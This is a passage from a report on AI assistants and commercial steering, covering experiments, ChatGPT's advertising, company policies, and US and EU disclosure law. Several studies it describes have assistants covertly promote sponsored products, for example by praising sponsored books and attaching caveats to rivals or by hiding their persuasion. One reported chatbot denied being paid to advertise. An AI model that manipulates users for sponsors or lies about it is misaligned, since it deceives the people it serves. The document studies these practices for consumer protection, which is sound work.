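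The five models in the book experiment, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. With only about 80 people per model in each version, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Claude had recommended the expensive sponsored flight much less often than most models, but the sponsored books cost no more than the others on average, so there was less reason to avoid recommending them.

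### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

In the persuasion group, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 = 17.9%

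People who became suspicious usually identified the right books, but nearly four in five never became suspicious. With hidden persuasion, only 14.6% reported bias.

Concealment also made the assistant less persuasive. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points, though it was still twice what chance would produce. A company that wants to avoid being caught would therefore lose some sales.

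The score is harder to interpret for people who saw labels. Someone can read the word "Sponsored" and still consider the advice fair, and so report no bias and score zero. The 35.1% therefore doesn't mean that the other 65% overlooked the labels.

### A book or a dollar

Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created "genuine conviction", because people the assistants had persuaded valued their books as much as everyone else did.

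But most people in every group gave up a book worth several dollars for $1, and in a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. Many participants evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked, and people with little at stake are easier to steer. The experiment can't show whether an assistant could steer the choice of a laptop or a pension in the same way.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, a drop equal to roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. People who had seen labels all along changed their minds as often as those who hadn't, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation at the end that they hadn't learned from the labels.

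(Participants never received the e-books. After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver them and paid out the price in cash. Everyone had made their choices expecting a real book.)

### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

Salvi and colleagues identified eleven strategies in the conversations. Six made a book sound better and five made it sound worse. Three language models then checked every description in the 1,207 persuasive conversations, and a strategy counted only if all three found it. Without instructions to hide the persuasion or labels on the books, the assistants used these strategies more often for sponsored books:

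- superlatives and emotional language (96 points more often)
- links to the reader's own tastes (65 points)
- plausible claims about the book's reception that the catalogue couldn't confirm (43 points)
- appeals to the book's popularity (33 points)
- claims that the catalogue showed to be false (3 points)

The assistants added caveats and warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. They also gave unsponsored books flat descriptions, with no reason to read the book, 42 percentage points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

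Criticism of the unsponsored books best predicted whether people chose a sponsored one. After allowing for the other strategies, conversations in which the assistant added caveats only to unsponsored books were about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than those in which it treated both kinds alike. Flat descriptions came next, at 19 points. The assistants praised the sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so the analysis couldn't measure how much praise mattered. These figures don't prove cause and effect, because the assistants chose their strategies as they talked and may have used more caveats with people who were already leaning towards the sponsored book.

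A flat description might steer readers away from a book because, following Grice's maxim of Quantity, they will take a dull sentence as a sign that there isn't much good to say about it. Checking the facts wouldn't reveal the steering, since the sentence can be accurate.

### Brands woven into ordinary answers

Book buyers at least know that they are shopping. At the University of Michigan, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, put advertisements into answers to everyday requests, such as planning a trip or writing a cover letter. (This is a different team from the one behind *GEOHunter*.)

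The study's program sorted each request into one of 576 topics and used the conversation to guess the user's age, job, interests and personality. It then picked a brand at random from the ten listed for that topic and told the model to work it subtly into the answer. If someone asked for a diet and exercise routine, the brand might be MyFitnessPal. In one teacher's cover letter, the model included a sentence about designing classroom materials in Canva.

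The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Each used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones, forming six groups of 28 to 31 people. The advertising groups saw a product promoted about eight times per conversation, which is probably more than a company would risk in a commercial assistant.

In the advertising groups, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn "simply because they are popular and trustable sources". Others mistook the advertisers' links for references.

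The label was a small blue link reading "Sponsored" in the bottom right corner of the answer. About half of the 58 people shown the label noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it to find out more. *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation of the study, reports that two people clicked, while the original paper reports three in one place and four in another.

About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising and often told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise, so asking an assistant whether a recommendation is sponsored is not a reliable check.

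Participants rated the answers before any survey question mentioned advertising. Among GPT-4o's answers, they rated those with unlabelled advertisements the most credible, helpful, relevant and convincing. Labelling the advertisements lowered the ratings on every scale, but participants still found those answers more helpful and credible than the ones without advertisements. With about 30 people per group, small differences could be due to chance. The advertisements probably did not improve the answers. When the researchers had GPT-4o judge a smaller model's answers on a standard test, it scored those with advertisements lower in every category.

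Opinions became more negative once the survey asked about advertising. Many people called it manipulative or intrusive, including some who had used the ad-free version. But different groups rated the labelled and unlabelled answers, and nobody rated the same answers again after learning about the advertisements, so the study can't show how much that knowledge would have changed a person's rating.

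### Do sponsorship labels work?

In the book experiment, 61.2% of choices were sponsored without the warning and labels and 55.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 12 percentage points fewer sponsored choices to 1 point more. The warning and labels may therefore have a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The comparison is also a little less secure because the two groups took part in separate experiments, one in January 2026 and one in February.

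Disclosure also gave people no protection in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), an experiment in which they chose between two virtual index funds, one better than the other in every respect that mattered. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund cut them by almost 30. The effect was just as strong when people learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had less influence than the chatbot.

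By contrast, NIM's *How Sponsored Content Affects Consumer Decisions in AI Powered Retail* reports that adding sponsored recommendations made a shopping assistant seem less trustworthy, and that people then followed its advice less. It made no significant difference whether the assistant's own recommendation was the sponsored product or a different one.

The content of the disclosure may explain part of the conflict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the disclosure varied:

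| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of people in every group knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so the AI label gave them no new information. The longer disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. This disclosure halved the effect and made people more critical of the campaign behind the chatbot.

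A "Sponsored" label falls between the two. It shows that money is involved, but not that the assistant was told to praise one book and find fault with the others. A shop could show customers those instructions, though the result might differ from the political one. People often have opinions about policy before a conversation starts, while someone choosing between unfamiliar books has little to weigh against the assistant's arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may pay less attention to a disclosure after seeing it many times.

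### Advertisements outside the answer

The persuasion results don't carry over directly to advertisements that a company keeps separate from the answer, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT. Placing a separate advertisement below an answer can't add caveats to the competing products in that answer. The closest comparison in the book experiment is the chat version with neutral descriptions, where 26.8% chose a sponsored book, but even there the assistant suggested the sponsored book itself.

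Early figures suggest that few people click on ChatGPT's advertisements. According to Search Engine Journal's *Trust in AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*, some advertisers reported a click-through rate of about 0.91%, compared with an average of 6.4% on Google Search. These reports come from a few companies, and people use the two services for different things.

Separate advertisements may not reduce trust in an assistant much either. In *Monetizing the Conversation*, Zhuang, Chen and Wan (2026) tested advertisements above, below, beside and inside a chatbot's answers in two online experiments, and found that the advertisements did not reduce users' satisfaction or trust. NIM's result was different, but it tested a shopping assistant whose recommendations were themselves sponsored, and people may not blame an assistant for a banner next to its answer.

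Labels do affect where people want an advertisement to appear. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, inserted the same advertisement at four points in each of 258 answers and asked people to compare the versions in pairs. From these choices they gave each position a strength v, with the four strengths adding up to 1. Leaving ties aside, the chance that people prefer position A to position B is:

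v(A) ÷ (v(A) + v(B))

When an advertisement was labelled, people preferred it at the end of the answer over a position late in the text 59% of the time (strengths of 0.364 and 0.252). Without a label, they preferred the end only 44% of the time (0.281 and 0.352). An unlabelled advertisement reads more like part of the answer, and people seem to mind it less within the text.

People also said they would be most likely to click an advertisement at the end of an answer, with or without a label. If people do what they say, a company that labels its advertisements could put them at the end, where users prefer them, without losing clicks. Every answer in the comparisons contained an advertisement, so the results can't show whether people would rather have none.

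### What this means for unpaid mentions

The book experiment compares books that the assistant argued for with books that it merely listed or criticised. The assistant named both groups, so the experiment can't measure the effect of an ordinary mention, such as the answer "Garmin, Coros, or Polar", which gives no argument for any of the brands.

An assistant can also argue for a product that nobody has paid it to promote. If a model describes a famous watch warmly and an unknown one in one flat sentence, the reader may be just as easily persuaded and as unlikely to notice. No experiment described here tested this. Salvi and colleagues would have needed another group, whose assistant recommended books chosen to suit the reader. Without that group, part of the rise from 26.8% to 61.2% may be what any enthusiastic recommendation would achieve.

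The Michigan study comes closer to implicit endorsement, since its brands appeared in passing and many readers assumed that the assistant had good reasons for naming them. The same assumption would apply to brands named without payment. But the study measured opinions and conversations, and nobody had to buy anything.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

Nearly all these experiments put people in a single conversation about a subject the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters an assistant for everyday use. After the first four weeks, one group's assistant spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive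 conversation.

The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. For a specific proposal of $1,500 a month, that works out to a shift of 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 from the open conversation.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The assistant's remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

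Users did notice something, rating the assistant slightly more biased than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the control group. A company that steers its users for months could lose some of them even if few can say what is wrong.

An assistant has better opportunities to influence people's shopping than their politics. Someone who asks which running watch to buy has raised the subject, wants a recommendation and may act on it the same day. The basic income result is therefore a better guide to the effect of brands slipped into unrelated answers than to the effect of advice a shopper has asked for. Velez and colleagues' method would also work for products. Researchers could give people an assistant for two months, have it favour randomly chosen brands, and compare what they buy.

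## What companies promise and what the law requires

In the book experiment, researchers told an assistant to argue for sponsored products. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT won't do this. It sells space below ChatGPT's answers but says advertisers can't buy a place in them. Other companies have chosen differently. Whether disclosure law applies depends mostly on payment, which is only one reason an assistant names a brand.

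### How ChatGPT's advertisements work

OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It began testing advertisements in the US on 9 February for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no advertisements. People on the Free plan can turn them off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation.

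According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system picks an advertisement using the current conversation, the advertisement's text and the page it links to. If the user has turned personalisation on, the system can also use past chats and saved memories. When several advertisements qualify, relevance and the advertisers' bids help decide which comes first. Someone planning a potluck dinner might see a labelled card for an enchilada kit below the answer.

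Advertisers can also supply "context hints", such as short notes on who a product suits or when people use it. *CHO-Bench* (2026) tested the effect of these hints on advertisements collected from ChatGPT in the United States. Without hints, the advertisement being tested ranked first 17.8% of the time. Hints about customer types raised this by 6 percentage points. More hints helped further. In one set-up, an advertisement rose 1.27 places with three hints and 3.16 with a hundred. The experiment used substitute ranking systems rather than OpenAI's own, and no competing advertisement had hints. In practice, rivals would write hints too, which could cancel out much of the gain. Advertisers use these hints to compete for the space below the answer, whereas generative engine optimization tries to influence the answer itself.

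The programme grew quickly during 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Test begins in the United States |
| 26 March | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| 5 May | US businesses start to get a tool for buying advertisements themselves |
| 11 August | OpenAI announces launches in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| 24 August | Launch in 31 European markets |
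| 16 September | OpenAI announces a test of Sponsored Agents |

The February, March and 11 August dates come from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives the European date and adds that advertisements there initially depend only on the conversation's topic and intent, and that further personalisation requires consent. In October, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a test of display advertisements. OpenAI's help page also describes a format with several pictures that appears only while ChatGPT is generating an image.

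OpenAI first charged advertisers each time their advertisement appeared. In May it added payment per click and tools that measure whether people go on to buy, as OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) explains. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported revenue goals of $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) puts advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August, or about $83 million a month. Even if OpenAI had earned that much every month since February, it would have needed nearly six times as much per month from September to reach its 2026 goal. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to sell more advertisements or find formats that work better.

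OpenAI introduced Sponsored Agents, a new advertising format, on 16 September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors and follow a link to the business's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation is labelled and separate from the original chat and ChatGPT's "independent answers". OpenAI is testing the format with selected US advertisers.

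A Sponsored Agent is more like a shop assistant than a banner advertisement. In the book experiment, a chatbot that argued for certain books had a large effect, and adding labels reduced it only slightly, if at all. But that chatbot looked like a general bookshop assistant. People who click on Garmin's advertisement and then chat with Garmin's agent know that it represents Garmin, and they may discount its advice more. Neither the book experiment nor the early figures for ChatGPT's ordinary advertisements can show how persuasive the new format is.

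### What answer independence covers

OpenAI's central promise, which it calls answer independence, is that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The company says that ads are clearly labeled and appear separately from answers, that the advertising system runs apart from the chat model, and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter the model's responses. It also states that showing an advertisement doesn't mean it endorses the advertiser or its products.

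The conversation helps select the advertisement, but ChatGPT can't see the advertisement by default. A user who wants to discuss it can choose "Ask ChatGPT", which shows the advertisement to the model. That discussion may come up in later chats if the user has allowed ChatGPT to refer to old ones.

This promise covers only payment. ChatGPT could repeat a ranking that a seller had planted, or favour the cloud services of OpenAI's partner Microsoft when writing code, without breaking it. The disclaimer about endorsement is also narrow, because it applies to the advertisement and not to brands that ChatGPT names in its answer. If ChatGPT suggests a Garmin and a Garmin advertisement appears underneath, readers could easily take each as support for the other, even if the systems that produced them shared no information.

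By design, the promise does not cover Sponsored Agents. OpenAI distinguishes conversations with them from ChatGPT's own answers, so the sponsoring business's interests can shape what the agent tells the user.

OpenAI's statement that advertisers can't alter answers doesn't directly address whether OpenAI itself might train ChatGPT to give answers that lead to more ad clicks. Its broader statement that ads don't influence answers would rule this out, as would its promise to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. But charging per click gives OpenAI a reason to care about what people do after reading an answer, and outsiders have to take its word that this never affects training.

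Promises can also become narrower. In January and February, OpenAI kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The October version of its help page instead refers to *personal* health, and allows some health and finance companies to advertise if they meet strict criteria. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. The wording on answer independence, however, has barely changed.

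### Who sees the advertisements

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, discusses who sees advertisements on the free and cheap plans. It draws on a study the three carried out with Ro Encarnación. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups, using the characteristics of particular neighbourhoods. They put 335 prompts to ChatGPT in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers.

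Accounts that represented poorer people were more likely to get advertisements. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one were multiplied by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, that becomes:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The account from the richer area would have about a third of the odds. This is approximate because 0.98 is rounded, and raising it to the 50th power magnifies the rounding error. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but they warn that their sample was too small to be sure.

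These results don't show why income made a difference. Advertisers may have chosen certain audiences, or the simulated people may have had different kinds of conversations. The difference is probably larger among real users, because anyone who pays for Plus sees no advertisements. The models in the flight experiment did the opposite, pushing the expensive sponsored flight harder to customers who seemed well off. But those models were giving the advice themselves, while a separate system places the advertisements in ChatGPT.

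SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* covers questions that the company, which sells software for tracking visibility in search, chose for their commercial interest. About one advertisement in seven was unrelated to the topic of the question. A single company had most of the advertisements in some subjects, with Booking.com at 62.57% for travel and Hungryroot, a grocery service, at 79.92% for food and drink. Advertisements appeared on 28.69% of health-care prompts in ChatGPT and on 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The ChatGPT figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rule on personal health, because a health-care question, such as one about the price of contact lenses, may reveal little about the person asking it.

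### What outsiders can and can't check

Anyone with a free account can see whether an advertisement is labeled and where it appears. Communicate Online reports that the advertisements in the simulated accounts were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text. If OpenAI moved advertisements into the answers or removed their labels, users would expose the change with screenshots within hours.

To see whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answer, a researcher has to know what it would have answered without the advertising. SE Ranking found that in 96.37% of cases the answer didn't cite the advertiser as a source. This makes it unlikely that advertisers are simply buying citations, but it doesn't rule out influence. An answer can recommend a brand without citing its website, and in the other 3.63% of cases ChatGPT might have cited a well-known advertiser anyway. A more useful study would compare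 how often ChatGPT cited the same advertisers' websites before and after they bought advertising.

One test would compare answers from accounts with and without advertisements. It would need many repeats because ChatGPT's answers vary so much. Suppose ChatGPT names a watch brand in 20% of answers and payment raises this to 22%. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), a researcher would need about 6,500 answers from each kind of account. The simulated accounts held far more conversations than that, so the test is feasible.

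Comparing Free and Plus accounts would still miss anything that affects both equally. If the same model serves both and OpenAI had trained it to favour certain products, the two sets of answers would match. Comparing answers before and after a company starts advertising can mislead too, because a company that launches a campaign usually gets more press coverage and web pages at the same time, and ChatGPT may be responding to those. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that clear labels do little to settle whether advertising influences answers, because users can't inspect the training for small adjustments in a product's favour. Somebody with access to OpenAI's systems could check whether advertising data reaches the people and programs that train the chat model.

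OpenAI reported in March that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust. It gave no figures, and the Michigan study showed that the trust people report is a poor guide in any case.

### Other companies' choices

In a February 2026 post called *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic said it would keep advertising out of Claude. It promised no sponsored links beside conversations, no influence by advertisers on Claude's answers and no product placements that users hadn't asked for. It gave the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising can explore the causes, while one that depends on advertising has a reason to consider whether it could sell the person something. Anthropic objects even to advertisements kept separate from Claude's answers, because they would give the company a reason to keep people talking. Anthropic could still change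 the policy, but it promises to explain why if it does. The company also benefits commercially from the contrast with ChatGPT.

Ji and colleagues give an economic argument on the other side. They model a single company that chooses the quality of its assistant, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. In the model, advertising can fund a useful service for people who would get nothing if the company relied on subscriptions alone. But some subscribers are worse off, including those who see no advertisements, because the company can charge more for the ad-free plan when the cheaper plans get worse. Consumers overall can do best when advertising is limited but not banned. The model is a simplified monopoly, whereas the market for assistants has several competitors.

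Google's policy depends on the product. Google extended advertising to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, as Maier and colleagues note. Ads can appear above, below and inside an AI Overview, according to Google's help pages for advertisers, so a sponsored product can be much closer to the generated text than in ChatGPT. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertising in the Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A few months later, Search Engine Land reported that neither Gemini nor Claude showed sponsored buttons, but that Google wasn't ruling them out.

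Perplexity, by contrast, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and then phased out its advertising, citing users' trust, according to *The Era of Ad-Supported AI*, a February 2026 article from a small AI news site. Ji and colleagues mention that Microsoft sells advertising formats designed for its Copilot assistant and that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising. Meta's approach could meet the literal terms of a promise of answer independence. Its assistant might give an impartial answer about running watches, and the user would then see ads for watches on Instagram that evening.

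xAI has announced the boldest plan. In August 2025 Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its assistant, Grok, as the Financial Times reported at the time. Musk's example was a user with a problem to solve, for whom an advertisement would offer the specific solution. That would turn a sponsored product into part of the advice, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to do.

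### Rules written for the models

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model must not steer users to serve its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasising one side. It also must not pursue certain goals for their own sake, including revenue and upselling for OpenAI.

Under Claude's constitution, Claude may consider the legal, financial and reputational harm its own behaviour could cause Anthropic, but it should otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical article about another company, it should help just as much with one about Anthropic. A user who asks which AI model to buy should therefore get the advice a disinterested expert would give.

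Both documents are about what a model aims to do, but a model can favour a product without aiming to. Dubash and Friedler found a slight bias towards a maker's own products, which could come from training data alone, and a ban on upselling would not remove it. To enforce impartial advice, a company has to measure what its models recommend, as VIBench does for cloud services.

The rules are also looser for businesses that build on a model. Anthropic lets them restrict Claude and adapt it to their needs, but not turn it against its users' interests. Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes recommended a sponsored flight at twice the price, and whether that works against users' interests in the sense Anthropic forbids is a matter of judgement.

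### US law on endorsements

The main US rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its Endorsement Guides how this applies to recommendations.

The Guides define an endorsement as an advertising, marketing or promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views of someone other than the advertiser. Consumers' beliefs determine whether the message counts as someone else's opinion, but not whether it is promotional. Most implicit endorsements by assistants therefore aren't endorsements in the legal sense. A reader of "Garmin, Coros, or Polar" may believe that an impartial expert has approved all three, but the answer isn't advertising if no seller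 had anything to do with it.

If a message is an endorsement, the Guides require disclosure of any material connection, meaning a link between endorser and seller that people wouldn't reasonably expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Payment is the obvious example, but free products and business or family ties can also count. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand. In 2023 the FTC revised the Guides to include endorsers that only appear to be a person, group or institution. This helps the Guides cover virtual influencers and makes it harder to argue that software can't endorse anything.

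In 2013, FTC staff told search engines to distinguish paid results from others, and to disclose payment aloud when a voice service reads out the results. In *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post on generative AI, the staff wrote that people should know when an AI's response steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The guidance is not binding in itself, so the FTC would have to show that a particular practice misled people. Still, it leaves little doubt that the staff would object to an assistant presenting a paid recommendation as its own.

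### Undisclosed steering and the July proposal

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that market AI systems. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, sets out the reasoning:

1. AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for accurate, objective and useful answers.
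2. Consumers reasonably rely on that.
3. A company that intentionally designs its system to pursue a different objective, without telling them, may therefore be deceiving them.

A clear disclosure could avoid the problem, but it has to be prominent enough to change what people expect. Fine print in the terms of service isn't sufficient.

The theory fits commercial steering well. If a travel website tells its assistant to guide customers towards sponsors, the assistant has an objective that customers don't know about and wouldn't expect. The proposal also refers to "ideological or other objectives", which could include a sponsor's sales. But the examples Inside Privacy describes are all about ideology, political or public pressure, or state laws, such as Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The FTC wrote the proposal in response to an executive order about those state laws, and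 a company accused of commercial steering would surely point this out. The statement also focuses on companies that market AI systems, so it is less clear how it would apply to a travel website that only uses someone else's model.

Intent also limits the theory. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC generally treats errors caused by the technology's limitations differently from deliberate steering. If a model names famous brands because they appear often in its training data, nobody has chosen to favor them, and the theory probably doesn't apply. A company would be in a weaker position if it had measured the bias, left it alone and kept advertising its assistant as objective.

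The FTC accepted comments until 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply Section 5, without adding a new offence. The FTC can already bring a case against hidden commercial steering.

### European rules on paid placement

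EU consumer law has a more specific ban. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always illegal, and since May 2022 these have included giving search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. Payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, and this definition fits a list written by an assistant. But the ban applies to results for a consumer's "online search query", and the directive doesn't mention assistants. The ban therefore seems more likely to cover a sponsored brand in a reply to a request for a running watch than one in an answer about training for a marathon.

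Other provisions cover much of that gap. The same directive bans hiding a practice's commercial purpose if that is likely to change the average consumer's decision. It also bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content. The E-Commerce Directive requires online services to clearly identify commercial messages and the businesses behind them. A paid mention in an answer would therefore need a label in Europe even if the answer wasn't a search result.

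The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to show, for each advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main reasons why the user is seeing it. The Act defines a platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, such as a social network. A private answer from an assistant doesn't fit that definition well. ChatGPT's web search fits the Act's definition of a search engine better, because that definition covers results "in any format". OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, above the threshold of 45 million for a very large search engine. The strictest duties begin four months after the European Commission notifies a company that it has designated the company's service as very large.

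Under those duties, a designated search engine must keep a public archive of its advertisements, so researchers wouldn't need simulated accounts to find out who advertises. The company must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to internal data for studying certain risks. That data might let them test whether advertising affects the answers, which the archive alone would not show.

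Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it's obvious. The rule doesn't address hidden sponsorship, and in the experiment on policy opinions, a label saying only that the content came from AI didn't make the chatbot less persuasive. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to decide and cause significant harm. This ban could cover an assistant that pressures people into ruinous loans, but it is unlikely to cover one that sells them an overpriced watch.

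The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so for now the existing rules still apply to AI assistants.

### Four reasons for naming a watch

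Suppose four people ask which running watch to buy, and each gets one name. The answers could look the same and have different causes:

| Why the assistant named the watch | Disclosure under US law | Disclosure under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| It was common in the training data, and nobody paid | Not required | Not required |
| The watchmaker paid the assistant's company | Required | Required |
| Google makes both the assistant and the watch | Required only if users wouldn't expect the connection | Usually not required |
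| A seller planted fake reviews that the assistant found | The seller is breaking the law, but the assistant's company has no payment to disclose | The same |

An unpaid mention has no sponsor to disclose, and neither system requires an assistant to explain that it named a brand mainly because the brand is famous. EU law comes closest, because it requires services that let consumers search for products from different sellers to explain the main factors behind their rankings. This duty might apply to an assistant with a shopping feature, but general search engines are exempt from it. An assistant's company could also be liable if it falsely advertised the assistant's recommendations as tested or impartial, but it would be liable for the advertising rather than the mention.

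Disclosure rules cover paid mentions, but it is hard to settle how much must be disclosed and who must do it. A "Sponsored" label may satisfy those rules even if the assistant praises the sponsor's watch and attaches caveats to all the others. Rules against misleading practices could still apply, but somebody would have to prove that a set of accurate caveats misled people. Responsibility is also unclear when the payment goes to someone other than the assistant's company. Pouryousef and colleagues found commission links in services that agents use to fetch information. The service gets the money, but the assistant writes the recommendation, and the assistant's company may not know about the link.

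An assistant's mention of its maker's own product doesn't fit rules that depend on payment. If Gemini suggests a Pixel Watch, Google hasn't paid anyone. The US Guides don't require disclosure of a connection that people already expect, and many users know that Google makes both products. They may not know this if they use the same model under another name in a retailer's app. In Europe, the ban on hidden payments for ranking doesn't apply to such a mention, and the Digital Services Act defines an advertisement as something a platform shows in return for payment.

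Competition law deals with self-preference more directly, as in the Google Shopping case. The Digital Markets Act's ban on favouring one's own products in rankings can extend to virtual assistants, but only if the Commission has designated the service. The law is harder to apply to coding agents. If an agent quietly installs its maker's cloud service for a company, the EU's consumer rules don't protect that company because it isn't a consumer. The FTC can protect small businesses from deception, but it would first have to identify a misleading claim in the code.

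When **manipulated web content** shapes an assistant's answer, the seller behind it is the wrongdoer. A US rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews, including ones written by AI, and bars companies from presenting review websites they control as independent. The EU directive prohibits fake consumer reviews and disguised advertising. A seller who pays for a dozen "independent" rankings probably breaks the law in both the US and the EU, whether a person or a model reads them. An assistant that repeats such a ranking received no payment and has no connection to disclose, so its answer can pass on an unlabelled advertisement.

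Deception law is harder to apply when hidden instructions are meant for a model. The law covers practices that mislead consumers, but the text in a "Summarize with AI" button goes to the model, whose answer may or may not mislead the user. A regulator could argue that the user is the real target. A seller who only makes a page clearer and adds true facts breaks no rule, even if those changes are the only reason the assistant names the seller's watch instead of a better one.

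## How an assistant can name products without overstating them

Rules about hidden payments don't stop people from reading too much into unpaid mentions of a brand. Developers can reduce this problem by changing how assistants present names, and users can help by changing how they ask. Each change prevents a different mistaken inference, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

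### Examples and recommendations

An assistant explaining how running shoes absorb shock might mention Nike as an example. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) shows why a reader shouldn't take that as advice. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories. In separate conversations, the models recommended brands and then picked one. The most common answer changed in 26 categories, including from Nike to Brooks for running shoes and from Rolex to Seiko for watches. Only 31% of a model's picks were the brand it usually named.

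Someone who buys the brand named in an example may therefore get a product the same model wouldn't have recommended. Adding "Nike is only an example here, not a recommendation" removes the implied endorsement and takes the user a few seconds to read. Parikh tested models, not readers, so it isn't clear how many people would take notice of such a sentence.

### Reasons

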